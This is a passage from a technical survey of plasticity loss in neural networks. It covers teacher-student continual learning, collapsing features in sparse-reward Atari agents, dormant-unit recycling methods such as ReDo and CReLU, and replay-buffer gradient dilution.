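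The active unit also changes faster at first. At V = 0.75 and h₂ = 0.03, it turns at a rate of 0.17, while the inactive unit's incoming weights grow at only about 0.009. As the active unit turns, it removes error that could otherwise have made the inactive unit's weights grow.

### What the experiment measured

The measured trajectories match this account. When the teachers were at right angles, the active unit moved slightly and then returned to its old position, while the idle unit grew until it aligned with the second teacher. When the teachers were identical, the idle unit stayed mostly idle, and the active unit moved at first but then returned to its earlier solution. It probably moved because its new output weight was too small and its incoming weights grew to compensate. At intermediate similarity, both units changed and forgetting was worst.

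Just after the switch, the active unit's size changed faster and the idle unit's size grew more slowly when the teachers were more similar.

Lee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a network with eight hidden units that classified pictures of clothing. The network first learned to tell T-shirts from sandals. For the second task, the researchers blended these pictures and labels with those of pullovers and sneakers, varying the proportions to control how similar the two tasks were. They measured a unit's importance by how much the test error rose when they silenced it.

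One or two units dominated at the end of the first task. The more similar the second task was to the first, the more the important units for the two tasks tended to overlap. The overlap varied widely between runs, but the whole distribution over 200 runs shifted upward with similarity. A unit's importance to both tasks is only indirect evidence of reuse, because it does not show how the unit's weights changed.

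### What would keep the idle unit idle

A dead unit would not respond to the second teacher, but no unit can be dead here because the function g is S-shaped. Even a ReLU unit with no bias would be active on half of these inputs, unless its weights were all zero.

Strong weight decay could also prevent recruitment. As in the two-weight network, the idle unit grows only if its signal exceeds the decay strength, which here means 0.45·m > λ. The limit on λ is 0.45 at V = 0 but only about 0.2 at V = 0.9. With λ = 0.3, the student could therefore recruit the idle unit for an unrelated task but not for a similar one.

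Weight decay during the first task matters less in this set-up, because the new output weights replace one of the two small factors with a larger one. Even if the idle unit's incoming weights had shrunk to zero, h₂ would give them a gradient on the second task. If both tasks shared the same output weights, the idle unit's output weight would have shrunk too, and the delay would grow with the length of the first task. Giving each task its own output weights partly resets the network, so the experiment does not test whether a new error alone would recruit the idle unit.

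Two units that are exact copies would stay identical if their new output weights were also equal. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, observed much the same behaviour in students whose two units had both learned the first teacher. When the new output weights were symmetric, the units continued to duplicate each other on the second task, so the student reused all of its units at every level of task similarity.

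### Comparing the old weights with fresh ones

The 2022 study was mainly about forgetting and unit use. It did not compare how fast the trained student and a newly initialized one learned the second teacher alone, so an idle unit starting to learn does not by itself show that the student kept its plasticity.

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021), an earlier paper on the same set-up, contains a partial comparison. Students initially made faster progress when the second teacher was more similar to the first. All of them then reached a plateau, and only those whose teachers were nearly at right angles left it during the run. The researchers state that the same student would have learned the second teacher without difficulty from random weights, but they left a systematic comparison to future work because the result would depend on how those weights were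 chosen.

This plateau may arise partly because the error is already small. Suppose that V is about 0.71, the active unit stays aligned with the first teacher, and the inactive unit learns only the missing direction. With output weights of 0.69 each, the two units remove 95 percent of the squared error, although neither matches the second teacher's unit. The remaining error gives them little gradient to turn towards the correct solution. Similarity between the tasks could therefore slow learning by letting the network get nearly the right output with the wrong units.

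The 2022 study's closest test against fresh weights used replay, which mixes examples from the first teacher into training on the second. Lee and colleagues compared students that kept their weights when the teacher changed with students that restarted from random weights. Keeping the old weights was better when the teachers were identical or at right angles, but restarting gave lower errors on both tasks when their similarity was intermediate. This disadvantage of the old weights is a loss of plasticity, even though the student had a spare unit.

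Lee and colleagues tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights in proportion to their importance for the first task. A strong penalty reduced forgetting and pushed the student towards using its inactive unit, but the error on the second task then levelled off. The researchers attribute this to the penalty making the network less flexible.

### Does the pattern hold in other networks?

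The account depends on some units being inactive after the first task. Lee and colleagues reported inactive units across the activation functions and network sizes they tried, but Jarvis and colleagues found that whether units are left inactive depends strongly on the starting weights. In a linear network, a unit whose outgoing weight starts much larger than its incoming weights learns faster, so it can finish learning before another unit begins. Unequal output weights had the strongest effect in their nonlinear student networks.

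When no unit was idle after the first task, forgetting fell steadily as similarity rose, without a peak in the middle. The peak also disappeared when one unit was idle but the active unit got a large new output weight. This fits the gradient formula, since a large h₁ makes the active unit turn quickly whether or not an idle one is available. Experiments on a task built from handwritten digits gave similar results.

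Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, found something closer to the opposite in students with ten units and teachers with five. When the task changed before the student's units had specialised, forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity. When it changed after they had specialised, forgetting fell as similarity rose. They measured forgetting at the end of training for the early change and at equal progress on the second task for the late one, so the results may not conflict directly. Still, an idle unit does not guarantee a peak at intermediate similarity.

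A peak in forgetting does not require idle units either. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) derives one for linear regression, which has no hidden units to reuse or recruit, when the model has a suitable surplus of parameters. The peak can also be temporary. In the 2021 experiments by Lee and colleagues, ReLU students showed a peak early in the second task, but later they forgot less when the tasks were more similar. The shape of the forgetting curve is therefore weak evidence about which units a network uses, and the direct measurements of units are more informative.

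In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) measured how much the activity of whole layers changed during later tasks in much larger networks. They trained residual networks, which have connections that bypass layers, on digit images with some of the pixels shuffled. The layers' activity changed less when the tasks were more similar. When they split photographs into tasks with many classes each, later tasks produced little further change, even in networks set up to change their features strongly. This supports the idea that networks reuse old features on similar tasks, but whole-layer measurements cannot show whether dissimilar tasks recruited inactive units.

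Marchetta and colleagues tested more directly whether little-used units can learn a new task. They froze the five student units with the largest output weights on the first task and trained only the other five. The student still learned the second task about as well, and it forgot much less. Freezing the least important units or a random selection led to substantially more forgetting. When they combined freezing with LoRA, which trains a compact correction to the old weights, a student that had already specialised left its plateau only if it had at least as many free units as the teacher had units.

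They also trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, on 50 classes of photographs and then on 10 new ones. Protecting the most important channels, which serve as the hidden units in this network, again reduced forgetting at equal performance on the new classes. Much of the new learning could therefore take place in the less important channels. But without protection, LoRA's changes fell on the important channels about as often as expected by chance, so they were not concentrated in the less important ones.

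## Atari games with rare rewards: representations that shrink towards zero

In the teacher experiments, the idle unit could learn because it still had a slope and a new outgoing weight. A network that trains for a long time on a target of zero can lose both. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. A standard hard case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which the player must avoid obstacles, find keys and cross several rooms before scoring much.

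### Why features shrink without rewards

Many game-playing agents use a network to predict the value of each action, meaning the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later counts as 0.37. The training target for a prediction is

target = reward now + γ · (predicted value of the next state)

While every reward is zero, each target is 99 percent of another prediction by the network, so repeated updates bring all predictions towards zero. The first nonzero reward changes some of the targets, so finding it changes the training task.

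Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analyse how this affects the network's features, which are the activities of its last hidden layer. In their model, each state of the game has its own list of features, and training adjusts these numbers directly. Leaving out the learning rates, the features and the list of output weights w change as follows:

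rate of the features in state x = (target − prediction) · w

rate of w = sum over states of (target − prediction) · (features in state x)

As in the two-weight network, w and the features each change at a rate that has the other as a factor. If w gets close to zero first, the features stop changing and can stay large.

Some agents have many outputs that share the same features. With enough independent outputs, every combination of features affects at least one of them, so the features themselves have to shrink. Lyle and Rowland prove this for the limit of infinitely many outputs with fixed output weights. Without rewards, the features then follow

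rate of Φ = −(I − γP) · Φ

where Φ is a table with a row for each state and a column for each feature, P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and I is the identity matrix. All features decay to zero, but at different speeds. A feature with the same value in every state decays at the rate 1 − γ = 0.01. One whose average value at the next step is always half its current value decays at the rate 1 − 0.5γ = 0.505. After ten units of time, the first feature keeps 90 percent of its size and the second only 0.6 percent. Features that change quickly from one state to the next therefore fade first, although the network may need them to give a rewarding state a higher value than its neighbours.

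In this model, a new error would quickly restore the shrunken features, because the output weights stay large. In a real network, recovery depends on how the output reached zero. The table shows a ReLU unit with input 1, incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, just after a reward has created an error of about 1.

| How the output became small | w | a | Size of w's gradient | Size of a's gradient |
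|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outgoing weight shrank | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| The feature shrank | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Both shrank | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The feature shrank and w passed zero | −0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows differ by only 0.002 in w, yet one unit recovers immediately and the other is dead. A random fluctuation can easily push a feature across this boundary when training holds it close to zero.

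Lyle and Rowland propose giving the network extra outputs that predict the values of randomly generated rewards. The targets for these outputs are non-zero, and the features no longer decay to zero in the same mathematical limit. An agent with this addition generally did well in Atari games with sparse rewards, particularly Montezuma's Revenge, but its learning was unstable in Seaquest, where rewards are frequent.

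### Measuring the collapse

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) call a network's declining ability to fit new targets "capacity loss". Their first measure, an early form of the probe-task test, trains saved copies of an agent's network to match a random network's outputs on states the agent has seen. The agent's own targets would have been misleading, because a network that can only output zero fits them perfectly when there are no rewards. In most of the games they tested, the error remaining after this training was modestly higher for copies saved later in the agent's training.

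The second measure, feature rank, estimates how easily the network could tell states apart by changing only its output weights. It is the number of singular values above 0.01 in a table of the features of n states, with every entry divided by √n. The singular values measure how large the features are along a set of perpendicular directions. If half the states have the features (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), both singular values are about 0.71, so the rank is 2. If the second group's features become (1, 0.01) instead, the two groups are nearly alike and the rank is 1. If the original features all shrink a hundredfold, the rank is 0.

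A dormancy score would miss this last kind of collapse, because it only compares units with their layer's average.

Lyle and colleagues compared Montezuma's Revenge with Pong, where points are frequent, and also tested Seaquest and a version of Pong that does not penalise the agent when its opponent scores. Only the games with sparse rewards showed a consistent decline in feature rank. The collapse was most severe in QR-DQN, an agent that predicts many points of the distribution of future reward instead of only its average. Without rewards, the agent learns to predict zero for all of these points at once, much as in the theorem, and the researchers suspect that the inputs to its ReLU units then became stuck below zero.

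In the same study, networks trained on games with frequent rewards also became worse at fitting random targets, although their feature rank did not consistently fall. In a wider test on 57 games, the feature rank of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to value learning, declined in most games after the first 10 million frames (screen images). Among the games where Rainbow played below human level, low feature rank was associated with scores of less than half the human average, and agents with higher rank tended to do better. This is only a correlation, and high rank did not guarantee a good score.

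The researchers trained networks of various sizes on sequences of tasks made from 1,000 handwritten digits. Small networks became worse at fitting later targets, while networks with about a million weights improved from task to task.

In one sequence of tasks, the first task had a target of 0 for every image. The second changed the target to 1 for images of the digit 0, the third for images of 0 and 1, and so on. This resembles an agent discovering its first rewards, but the later tasks are also harder. The best constant guess has a squared error of 0 on the first task, about 0.09 on the second and 0.25 when half the digits have the target 1. Rising error in the small networks is therefore weaker evidence of capacity loss here than in the sequences with random targets, where difficulty stays about the same.

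### Holding the features up with extra targets

Lyle and colleagues' remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), tries to preserve the outputs that a fresh network could produce. It works in three steps:

1. Before training, add ten extra outputs to the last hidden layer and save a copy of the whole network.
2. For each state in a training batch, calculate the copy's ten extra outputs and multiply them by 100. These are the extra targets.
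3. Add the squared differences between the current extra outputs and these targets to the usual loss, with a weight of 0.1.

The added loss is

0.1 · average over states of Σᵢ (gᵢ(x) − 100 · gᵢ⁰(x))²

where gᵢ is the current network's extra output and gᵢ⁰ is the saved copy's. The extra outputs are weighted sums of the features, so if the features shrink to zero, the extra outputs do too, and their errors become large. InFeR therefore keeps an error term alive when the game supplies none. It could not revive a layer whose units were already all dead.

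Lyle and colleagues tested InFeR on Montezuma's Revenge by adding it to Double DQN, a simpler agent than Rainbow. Double DQN explores only by occasionally choosing a random action, and alone it scored zero throughout 200 million frames of training. With InFeR, it overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million frames, even though Rainbow explores in a more sophisticated way. Adding InFeR to Rainbow also greatly improved its performance.

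The researchers conclude that poor exploration is not the only reason agents fail at this game. But an agent can only learn from rewards it receives, so InFeR probably also changed which states the agent reached. An agent usually chooses the action with the highest predicted value. If its features barely differ between states, it may keep choosing the same action. InFeR preserves these differences, which could lead the agent to vary its actions more. The ordinary agent may also have received a few rewards by chance and learned nothing from them, but a score of zero would not show whether this happened.

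Across all 57 games, InFeR improved Rainbow on average, mostly in games where Rainbow played worse than humans. It slowed learning in some others, including Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed this disadvantage, which suggests that InFeR had been using up features the smaller network needed. Giving Rainbow a set of fixed random features instead did not improve its scores. InFeR's benefit must therefore come from how it changes training in the earlier layers, and not just from having random features available.

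### When the first reward arrives

Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, describes one agent that recovered. It was learning the version of Pong without penalties. It scored no points during its initial period of random play, and its features collapsed. After several million frames, its feature rank rose sharply, and it solved the game shortly afterwards. Lyle concludes that agents can recover, but that their play does not improve until they do.

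A reward probably started this recovery, because without one the targets only pull predictions towards zero. Some units must still have had a nonzero slope, or regained one as their inputs changed. But this was a single run, and the curves for feature rank and score do not show how long the network took to respond to its first reward.

*DrM* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tracked dormant units in agents that control simulated robots from camera images. When an agent was learning to make a one-legged robot hop, a large share of its units was dormant while the robot lay still. The share fell as the robot began to crawl, then stand and finally hop. The reward stayed minimal at first even as the robot progressed, so a rise in reward cannot have caused the first drop in dormancy.

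The movement may have lowered the count of inactive units, because a moving robot sees more varied images. Units that respond to the new images would count as active even if none of their weights had changed. A stronger test would measure the same units on a fixed set of images before and after the first reward.

Xu and colleagues did test an intervention. Every 200,000 frames, their method mixes the agent's weights with new random ones:

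new weights = α · old weights + (1 − α) · random weights

The more units are dormant, the smaller α is. The method also adds more random noise to the agent's actions when many units are dormant, and relies more on past successes when few are. On three tasks with a simulated hand, leaving out the weight mixing lowered the success rate by close to 40 percent, and so did replacing the noise rule. Changing the weights can therefore help an agent that is stuck. But the mixing affects every weight, including those of active units, and can change the agent's behaviour directly, so the experiment does not show that reactivating dormant units caused the improvement, or that a reward can reactivate them.

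### Collapsed features or undiscovered rewards

Lyle names two ways to improve an agent's performance: helping it find more reward, and ensuring it can learn from the reward it finds. The two-weight equations show how these differ. Suppose a reward of 1 occurs in one state that makes up a thousandth of the training examples, and the network has a separate pair of weights for this state. The network takes about 550 units of time to reach half the correct value if these weights start at 0.5, and about 4,600 if they start from a collapsed value of 0.01. The rarity of the reward slows learning a thousandfold in both cases, and the collapse slows it by another factor of eight.

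Rare rewards can greatly slow learning even when there are no features to collapse. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solve a linear model in which an agent must end its movement close to a target. In the simplest version, learning time grows exponentially with the square of the initial distance, so an agent that starts six target-widths away instead of four takes roughly 9,000 times as long to learn. If the agent adjusts its random exploration to the remaining distance, the same increase in distance makes learning take only about three times as long. The gradient in this model is small because the agent seldom hits the target, not because of a problem with the pathway terms.

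Too little exploration can also produce symptoms that look like lost plasticity. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) study agents that add random noise of size σ to their actions. They prove that, under certain conditions, as the noise shrinks, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the sharpness of the loss surface in proportion to 1/σ². These agents can therefore become hard to train because their gradients are too large. Plasticity loss can also contribute to insufficient exploration, according to Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

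One way to separate the causes is to restore plasticity without immediately changing the agent's behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) freeze part of a saved agent's network, add the output of a new trainable part, and subtract the output of a frozen copy of that new part. The two new outputs cancel at first, so the predictions don't change, but the network gains fresh weights. This raised scores in Phoenix, where the agent had stopped improving, and in Space Invaders, where its progress had slowed. It did not help in Assault, where the researchers attribute the stall to exploration.

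In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) took an agent that had stopped improving at Montezuma's Revenge and started a new agent of the same design from the position where the first had stalled. Both agents received a bonus for exploring. The new agent reliably got further, with a maximum score of 14,500, which suggests that lack of exploration was not the only reason the first had stalled. The new agent trained only on states beyond that position, so Fedus and colleagues attribute the stall to interference between what the network learns about different parts of the game, which is a different problem from collapsed features.

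In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) kept the starting position the same and changed only the training rule. All their agents received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states in Montezuma's Revenge, so they had a learning signal even when the game gave no reward. In 20 runs, agents earned more reward if training also pulled their weights slightly towards their initial values or towards new random ones. This gain probably doesn't come from preventing the collapse that zero targets cause, because the bonus keeps the targets from being zero everywhere. Each new room also changes the images the network receives, so an agent that explores well can still lose plasticity.

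## Game-playing agents with moving targets: the growth of dormant units

Even when an agent earns frequent rewards, its task changes during training, because most of each training target is one of the network's own predictions, which change as it learns. DQN (deep Q-network), the agent that Rainbow and Double DQN build on, stores its last million steps of play in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches from it. As before, each target is the reward plus γ times a predicted value of the next state, which in DQN is the highest value predicted for any possible action there. DQN takes this prediction from a target network, an older copy of its own network. It updates the copy every few thousand steps, and the targets stay fixed between updates.

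Suppose a game gives a single reward of 1, γ is 0.99, all predictions start at zero, and the network fits its targets perfectly before each replacement of the target network. The last state before the reward has a target of 1 from the start. The state before it has a target of 0 until the first replacement and 0.99 afterwards. A state 100 steps from the reward has a target of 0 until the 99th replacement, then 0.37. The targets change this way even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. If its play improves, it reaches new screens, so the inputs change too.

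### Moving targets and new data

Sokar and colleagues counted the dormant units in DQN, using a threshold of zero, and found that their share rose steadily during training on Atari games. The share also rose in an agent designed to learn from little data and in SAC, an agent that controls simulated robots.

To find out whether the targets or the inputs were responsible for the growth of dormant units, the researchers first trained an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, it jumped at each shuffle and rose overall. They used gradient descent with momentum, so such jumps can occur without Adam's oversized steps.

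The researchers then trained agents on a fixed set of recorded play, so the inputs no longer changed, but dormant units still accumulated. When they also replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant units fell. Moving targets are therefore enough to produce dormant units without new data. The evidence that new data matter little is weaker, because no experiment changed the inputs while holding the targets fixed.

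Dormancy also depended on how often the agent trained. DQN normally makes one update for every four steps of play, a replay ratio of 0.25. Raising the ratio to as much as 2 produced more dormant units, and performance collapsed. At a ratio of 1, dividing the learning rate by four improved scores and reduced dormancy, but many units still became dormant. The share of dormant units stayed about the same when the layers were made two or four times as wide.

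### Whether dormant units come back

Sokar and colleagues conclude that dormant units stay dormant. They compared the units that were dormant at each point with those that had been dormant earlier, dividing the number in both sets by the size of the smaller set. This overlap rose during training, but a high overlap does not prove that revival is rare. If ten units have ever been dormant and only five still are, the overlap is 5/5 = 1 even though five have revived.

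In their other test, they removed every unit they found dormant during training. The agent's performance did not change, so any units that would have become active again were not important to its performance.

Another experiment tested plasticity directly by comparing a fresh network with one that had trained on the game Demon Attack for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1 and had many dormant units. Both were trained to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. The fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse and gained more dormant units. Small gradients alone would have left the old network's performance roughly unchanged, so its active units must still have been changing in ways that did not help.

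Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU reduced dormancy only slightly. Leaky units can still get very small gradients. Adam usually rescales these, but this DQN used an ε of 0.00015, far larger than the 10⁻⁹ used in the random-label experiments. With the DQN's ε, a constant gradient of 0.00001 moves a weight by only about 6 percent of the learning rate per step. Small gradients could therefore slow learning in these agents even with Adam.

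### Recycling the dormant units

Sokar and colleagues propose ReDo (recycling dormant neurons). Every 1,000 training steps, ReDo scores each unit's activity on a batch of 64 states. It then gives any unit whose score is at or below the threshold τ new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

If the unit was silent, the reset does not change the network's output. With τ = 0.1, the usual setting, ReDo also resets some weakly active units, so the output changes slightly. As in the earlier example with a = 0, the incoming weights can change only after the outgoing weights have changed. Random outgoing weights would avoid this delay, but they lowered scores because they disturbed the output.

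In runs of 10 million frames on 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the collapse at high replay ratios and let DQN benefit from the extra updates. At a ratio of 1, it outperformed both weight decay and periodic resets of a whole layer. Removing dormant units had made no difference, so the improvement probably came from what the replacement units learned. Resetting randomly chosen units or the most active ones, instead of the dormant ones, made performance collapse.

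ReDo did not improve SAC on four robot tasks, while periodic resets and weight decay made SAC worse in most cases. The researchers suggest that the networks were larger than the tasks required. When they halved the networks' width for a simulated four-legged robot, the average score was 3,964 without ReDo and 4,472 with it, but the scores varied too much between runs to show a clear benefit.

### Returning to a game

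Switching games changes the inputs, the rewards and the effects of the agent's actions at once. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Rainbow on five Atari games in a repeating cycle, with 20 million frames per visit. The agent kept its weights and replay buffer when the game changed. The buffer held one million frames, so new data had fully replaced the previous game's data after a twentieth of each visit.

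Rainbow played relatively well on its first visits. When it returned to a game, it learned more slowly and usually finished with a lower score, and in some games it eventually stopped improving. Forgetting alone cannot explain this, because a fresh agent has no memory of the game either. The researchers used Rainbow's own first visit to each game as the comparison instead of running a new agent for every visit. They saw the same decline with ten games, with visits of 10 or 50 million frames, and with DQN. Each curve in the five-game experiment averages only five runs, because some of the experiments took more than a month.

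Halfway through its tenth visit to the game Alien, the weights of an agent that cycled through games changed only 20 percent as much as they had at the same point in the first visit, although its loss had grown large. In an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames, the weights changed 75 percent as much as they had at first, and the loss fell. That agent's weight changes shrank at least partly because it had less error to correct. The cycling agent still had large errors, so its small weight changes need another explanation.

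The number of nonzero gradients and the sum of their absolute values had fallen almost to zero, but the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) had fallen less. These measures can differ if the gradient becomes concentrated in fewer weights. If 1,000 weights each have a gradient of 0.01, the sum is 10 and the L2 norm is about 0.32. If only ten weights have nonzero gradients, each of 0.1, the sum falls to 1 but the L2 norm is still about 0.32.

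Activity also collapsed in the two 512-unit hidden layers that follow Rainbow's convolutional layers, which process the screen image. On average, fewer than 1 percent of the units in each layer were active. Abbas and colleagues infer that this inactivity made the gradients small, which fits the gradient formula for inactive ReLU units.

An average of 1 percent could mean that nearly all the units were dead, or that each was active on 1 percent of states. In the second case, each unit would be active on at least one state in about 28 percent of random batches of 32, and its weights would get a gradient from those batches. The number of nonzero gradients fell almost to zero, which suggests that many units were inactive nearly all the time.

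This is the closest match so far to the idea that small gradients prevent a network from learning a new task. The error was large, and the measurements suggest that the pathway terms were the weak part. But the researchers took these measurements 10 million frames after each switch, halfway through a visit. The measurements would look the same whether the units were already inactive when the game changed or the new game's errors silenced them, as new labels did in the image experiments.

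### Keeping half the units active

Abbas and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing ReLU with concatenated ReLU, or CReLU. It turns each weighted sum z into two outputs, max(0, z) and max(0, −z), with separate outgoing weights a₊ and a₋. Together they contribute

a₊ · max(0, z) + a₋ · max(0, −z)

If z is positive, the gradient of an incoming weight w is e·a₊·x, and if z is negative, it is −e·a₋·x. One of the two outputs is active unless z is exactly zero. With CReLU, the single ReLU unit that failed on the reversed target could train on max(0, x) and then fit max(0, −x) by reducing a₊ to 0 and raising a₋ to 1, without changing w.

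With CReLU, Rainbow maintained or improved its performance on repeated visits to all five games. About half the outputs stayed active, the number of nonzero gradients did not fall, and the weights kept changing. CReLU doubles the number of outputs, so the researchers also tested a version with fewer weights than the original network. This smaller version scored lower than the larger one but did not lose plasticity. When agents learned a single game from scratch, CReLU and ReLU performed about equally well, so CReLU's advantage seems specific to repeated task changes.

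This is good evidence that keeping units active preserves plasticity, although CReLU could also help in other ways. The agents used CReLU from the start, so the experiment does not show that it could revive a network whose units had already become inactive. CReLU did not prevent forgetting, and the agents had to relearn each game when they returned to it.

Smaller task changes sometimes caused fewer problems. Many Atari games have several modes with slightly different rules. Rainbow lost plasticity when it cycled through modes of Breakout, most severely in modes that gave the player more control over the ball. In Freeway, it relearned modes faster on later visits and exceeded its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all but one mode. These results do not support the idea that a more drastic change restarts learning, although it is hard to tell in advance how different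 two modes are.

### Choosing units by gradient

ReDo chooses which units to reset based on their activity, which worked poorly for the simulated dog mentioned earlier. In that agent's network, a unit's measured activity depends partly on other units. Liu and colleagues instead choose units with small gradients and apply the same kind of reset as ReDo.

Their printed score uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's activity. For a unit with error e and one outgoing weight a, this gradient is e·a, which leaves out the unit's own slope. A dead unit with an error of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 would have a gradient of 6, so it would not seem inactive. Their proof instead uses the gradient that reaches the incoming weights, which includes the slope. Under that definition, any ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input scores zero, so the gradient score finds all the units that ReDo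 finds at τ = 0. It can also find active units that get little gradient.

In an ordinary ReLU image classifier that received new classes over time, gradient-based resets and ReDo improved accuracy by similar amounts. Their results differed more in the network with bypass connections and normalisation. On four tasks with a simulated dog or humanoid, gradient-based resets raised scores by 8 to 21 percent compared with the same agent without resets. ReDo raised scores by 17 percent on one task and lowered them by 4 to 8 percent on the other three. These averages come from three runs per task.

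A unit might have a small gradient because it already works well, in which case resetting it would be harmful. To check this, Liu and colleagues removed low-scoring units during training. Removing units with small gradients reduced performance only slightly, and less than removing units with low activity did. Most of the units with small gradients were therefore contributing little.

The researchers also followed 1,000 units with small gradients through the rest of training, and none rose above the threshold again. The agent's targets kept changing throughout, but this did not restore those units' share of the gradient. But the score is relative to the layer's average, so it would not show a recovery in which all the layer's gradients grew together.

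### Why units die after the encoder

In a 2025 study of agents with widened networks, Sokar and Castro found that a large share of the dormant units were in the layer that receives the encoder's output. The encoder is the stack of convolutional layers that turns each screen into a long list of numbers. Reducing the number of inputs to the receiving layer, by averaging the encoder's output over the screen, left fewer units dormant. Sokar and Castro did not test why units became dormant in that layer.

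Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, tests two possible causes in agents whose encoders keep their random starting weights. Each encoder turns a screen into 3,136 numbers, which feed a layer of 64 ReLU units. One possible cause is what Norton calls the offset:

offset = (length of the average input) ÷ √(sum of the variances of the inputs)

A unit's weighted sum has a constant part, which comes from the average input, and a part that varies from screen to screen. For random weights, the ratio of the constant part to the varying part is typically about equal to the offset. In Pong, most of the screen stays bright and unchanged, and the median offset is 27.5. A unit with random weights is therefore usually either active on every screen or silent on every screen.

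If the starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, on average at most half of the units are silent on every screen before training. After training, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units were alive, meaning active on at least 1 percent of screens, so many must have died during training.

Norton reduced the offset to between 0.7 and 0.8 by subtracting the average screen from every screen. The table gives the results after 50 million steps, with ranges across six sets of starting weights.

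| Encoder and screens | Pong: live units of 64 | Pong: steps to a score of 18 | Breakout: live units of 64 | Breakout: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, original screens | 3–6 | not reached | 9–26 | 15–27 |
| Frozen, average subtracted | 59–63 | 3.3–4.6 million | 30–37 | 21–24 |
| Trained, original screens | 63–64 | 2.8–4.6 million | 43–55 | 219–241 |
| Trained, average subtracted | 64 | 1.7–2.3 million | 42–53 | 226–254 |

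In Pong, subtracting the average kept nearly all the units alive and let agents with frozen encoders learn about as fast as agents with trained encoders did on the original screens. Norton also tested shifting the encoder's output while leaving the screens unchanged. Lowering the offset kept 56 to 63 units alive, while raising it left only 2 or 3. Both methods also changed the size of the inputs, so the experiments do not separate the effect of the offset from the effect of size.

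A simple weighted sum of the encoder's outputs on the original Pong screens could still recover the positions of the ball and paddles fairly accurately. The slow learning therefore probably came from the layers after the encoder, not from missing information.

The other possible cause is that Adam's steps on a unit's weights add up when they all push the unit's sum in the same direction, as in the random-label experiments. The sum of a unit with 3,136 inputs can then move 49 times as far as that of a unit with 64 inputs of similar size. In Breakout, the layer after the encoder, whose units have 3,136 inputs each, lost a median of 75 percent of its units, while the next layer, whose units have 64 inputs each, lost 27 percent.

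Keeping more units alive in Breakout did not reliably improve learning. Dividing the first layer's learning rate by 49 kept 36 to 46 units alive, but scores fell. The lower learning rate may itself have slowed learning, so this result does not show that the extra units were useless. Subtracting the average screen also kept more units alive but did not clearly improve the average score.

When Norton trained the encoder as well, some dormant units became active again. On the original Pong screens, the number of live units fell to between 16 and 23 within about half a million steps, then rose to 63 or 64 by the end. Over the same run, the offset fell from between 24 and 34 to about 0.4. Changes in the encoder's output may have brought the units' inputs back into a range where they could respond, but Norton did not test this.

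These agents learned with PPO, which adjusts the choice of actions directly, so their results may not apply to DQN. In an earlier Breakout experiment with a trained encoder, the layer after the encoder also kept nearly as many live units as the layer that followed it. Norton's results therefore suggest why units might die in the layer after the encoder in Sokar and Castro's agents, but they do not establish the cause.

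### When old data dilute the new

Small gradients need not come from silent units. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, analyse an idealised agent that adds one episode of play to its replay buffer and then trains until its loss reaches a minimum before adding another. When episode k arrives, the network is already at the minimum for the first k − 1 episodes, so their combined gradient is zero if their targets stay the same. The starting gradient is then

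(1/k) · (gradient from the new episode) + (gradient from changes in the targets)

If the targets stay fixed, the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of episodes in the buffer. With 1,000 episodes, a new episode whose gradient is 10 adds 0.01 to the average. Wu and colleagues argue that such a small gradient can leave the network near a saddle point for a long time.

The target for the last step of an episode stays fixed because no further value follows it, but targets for earlier steps depend on the network's changing predictions. If a change in the targets adds 0.1 to the average gradient, it adds ten times the new episode's contribution in the example. The theorem therefore does not show that the whole gradient of a value-learning agent decays like 1/k. Real replay buffers also have a limited size. If a buffer holds 1,000 episodes of equal length, the newest episode's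 share never falls below 1/1,000.

This kind of gradient is small because the errors are close to zero on most of the data, so the pathway terms can still be normal in size. It may delay learning from new experience, but it is not necessarily a loss of plasticity. A fresh network would have larger gradients partly because it would also have to learn the old data.

The proposed remedy, Sample Weight Decay, chooses recent data more often. Each stored step gets the weight

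weight = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

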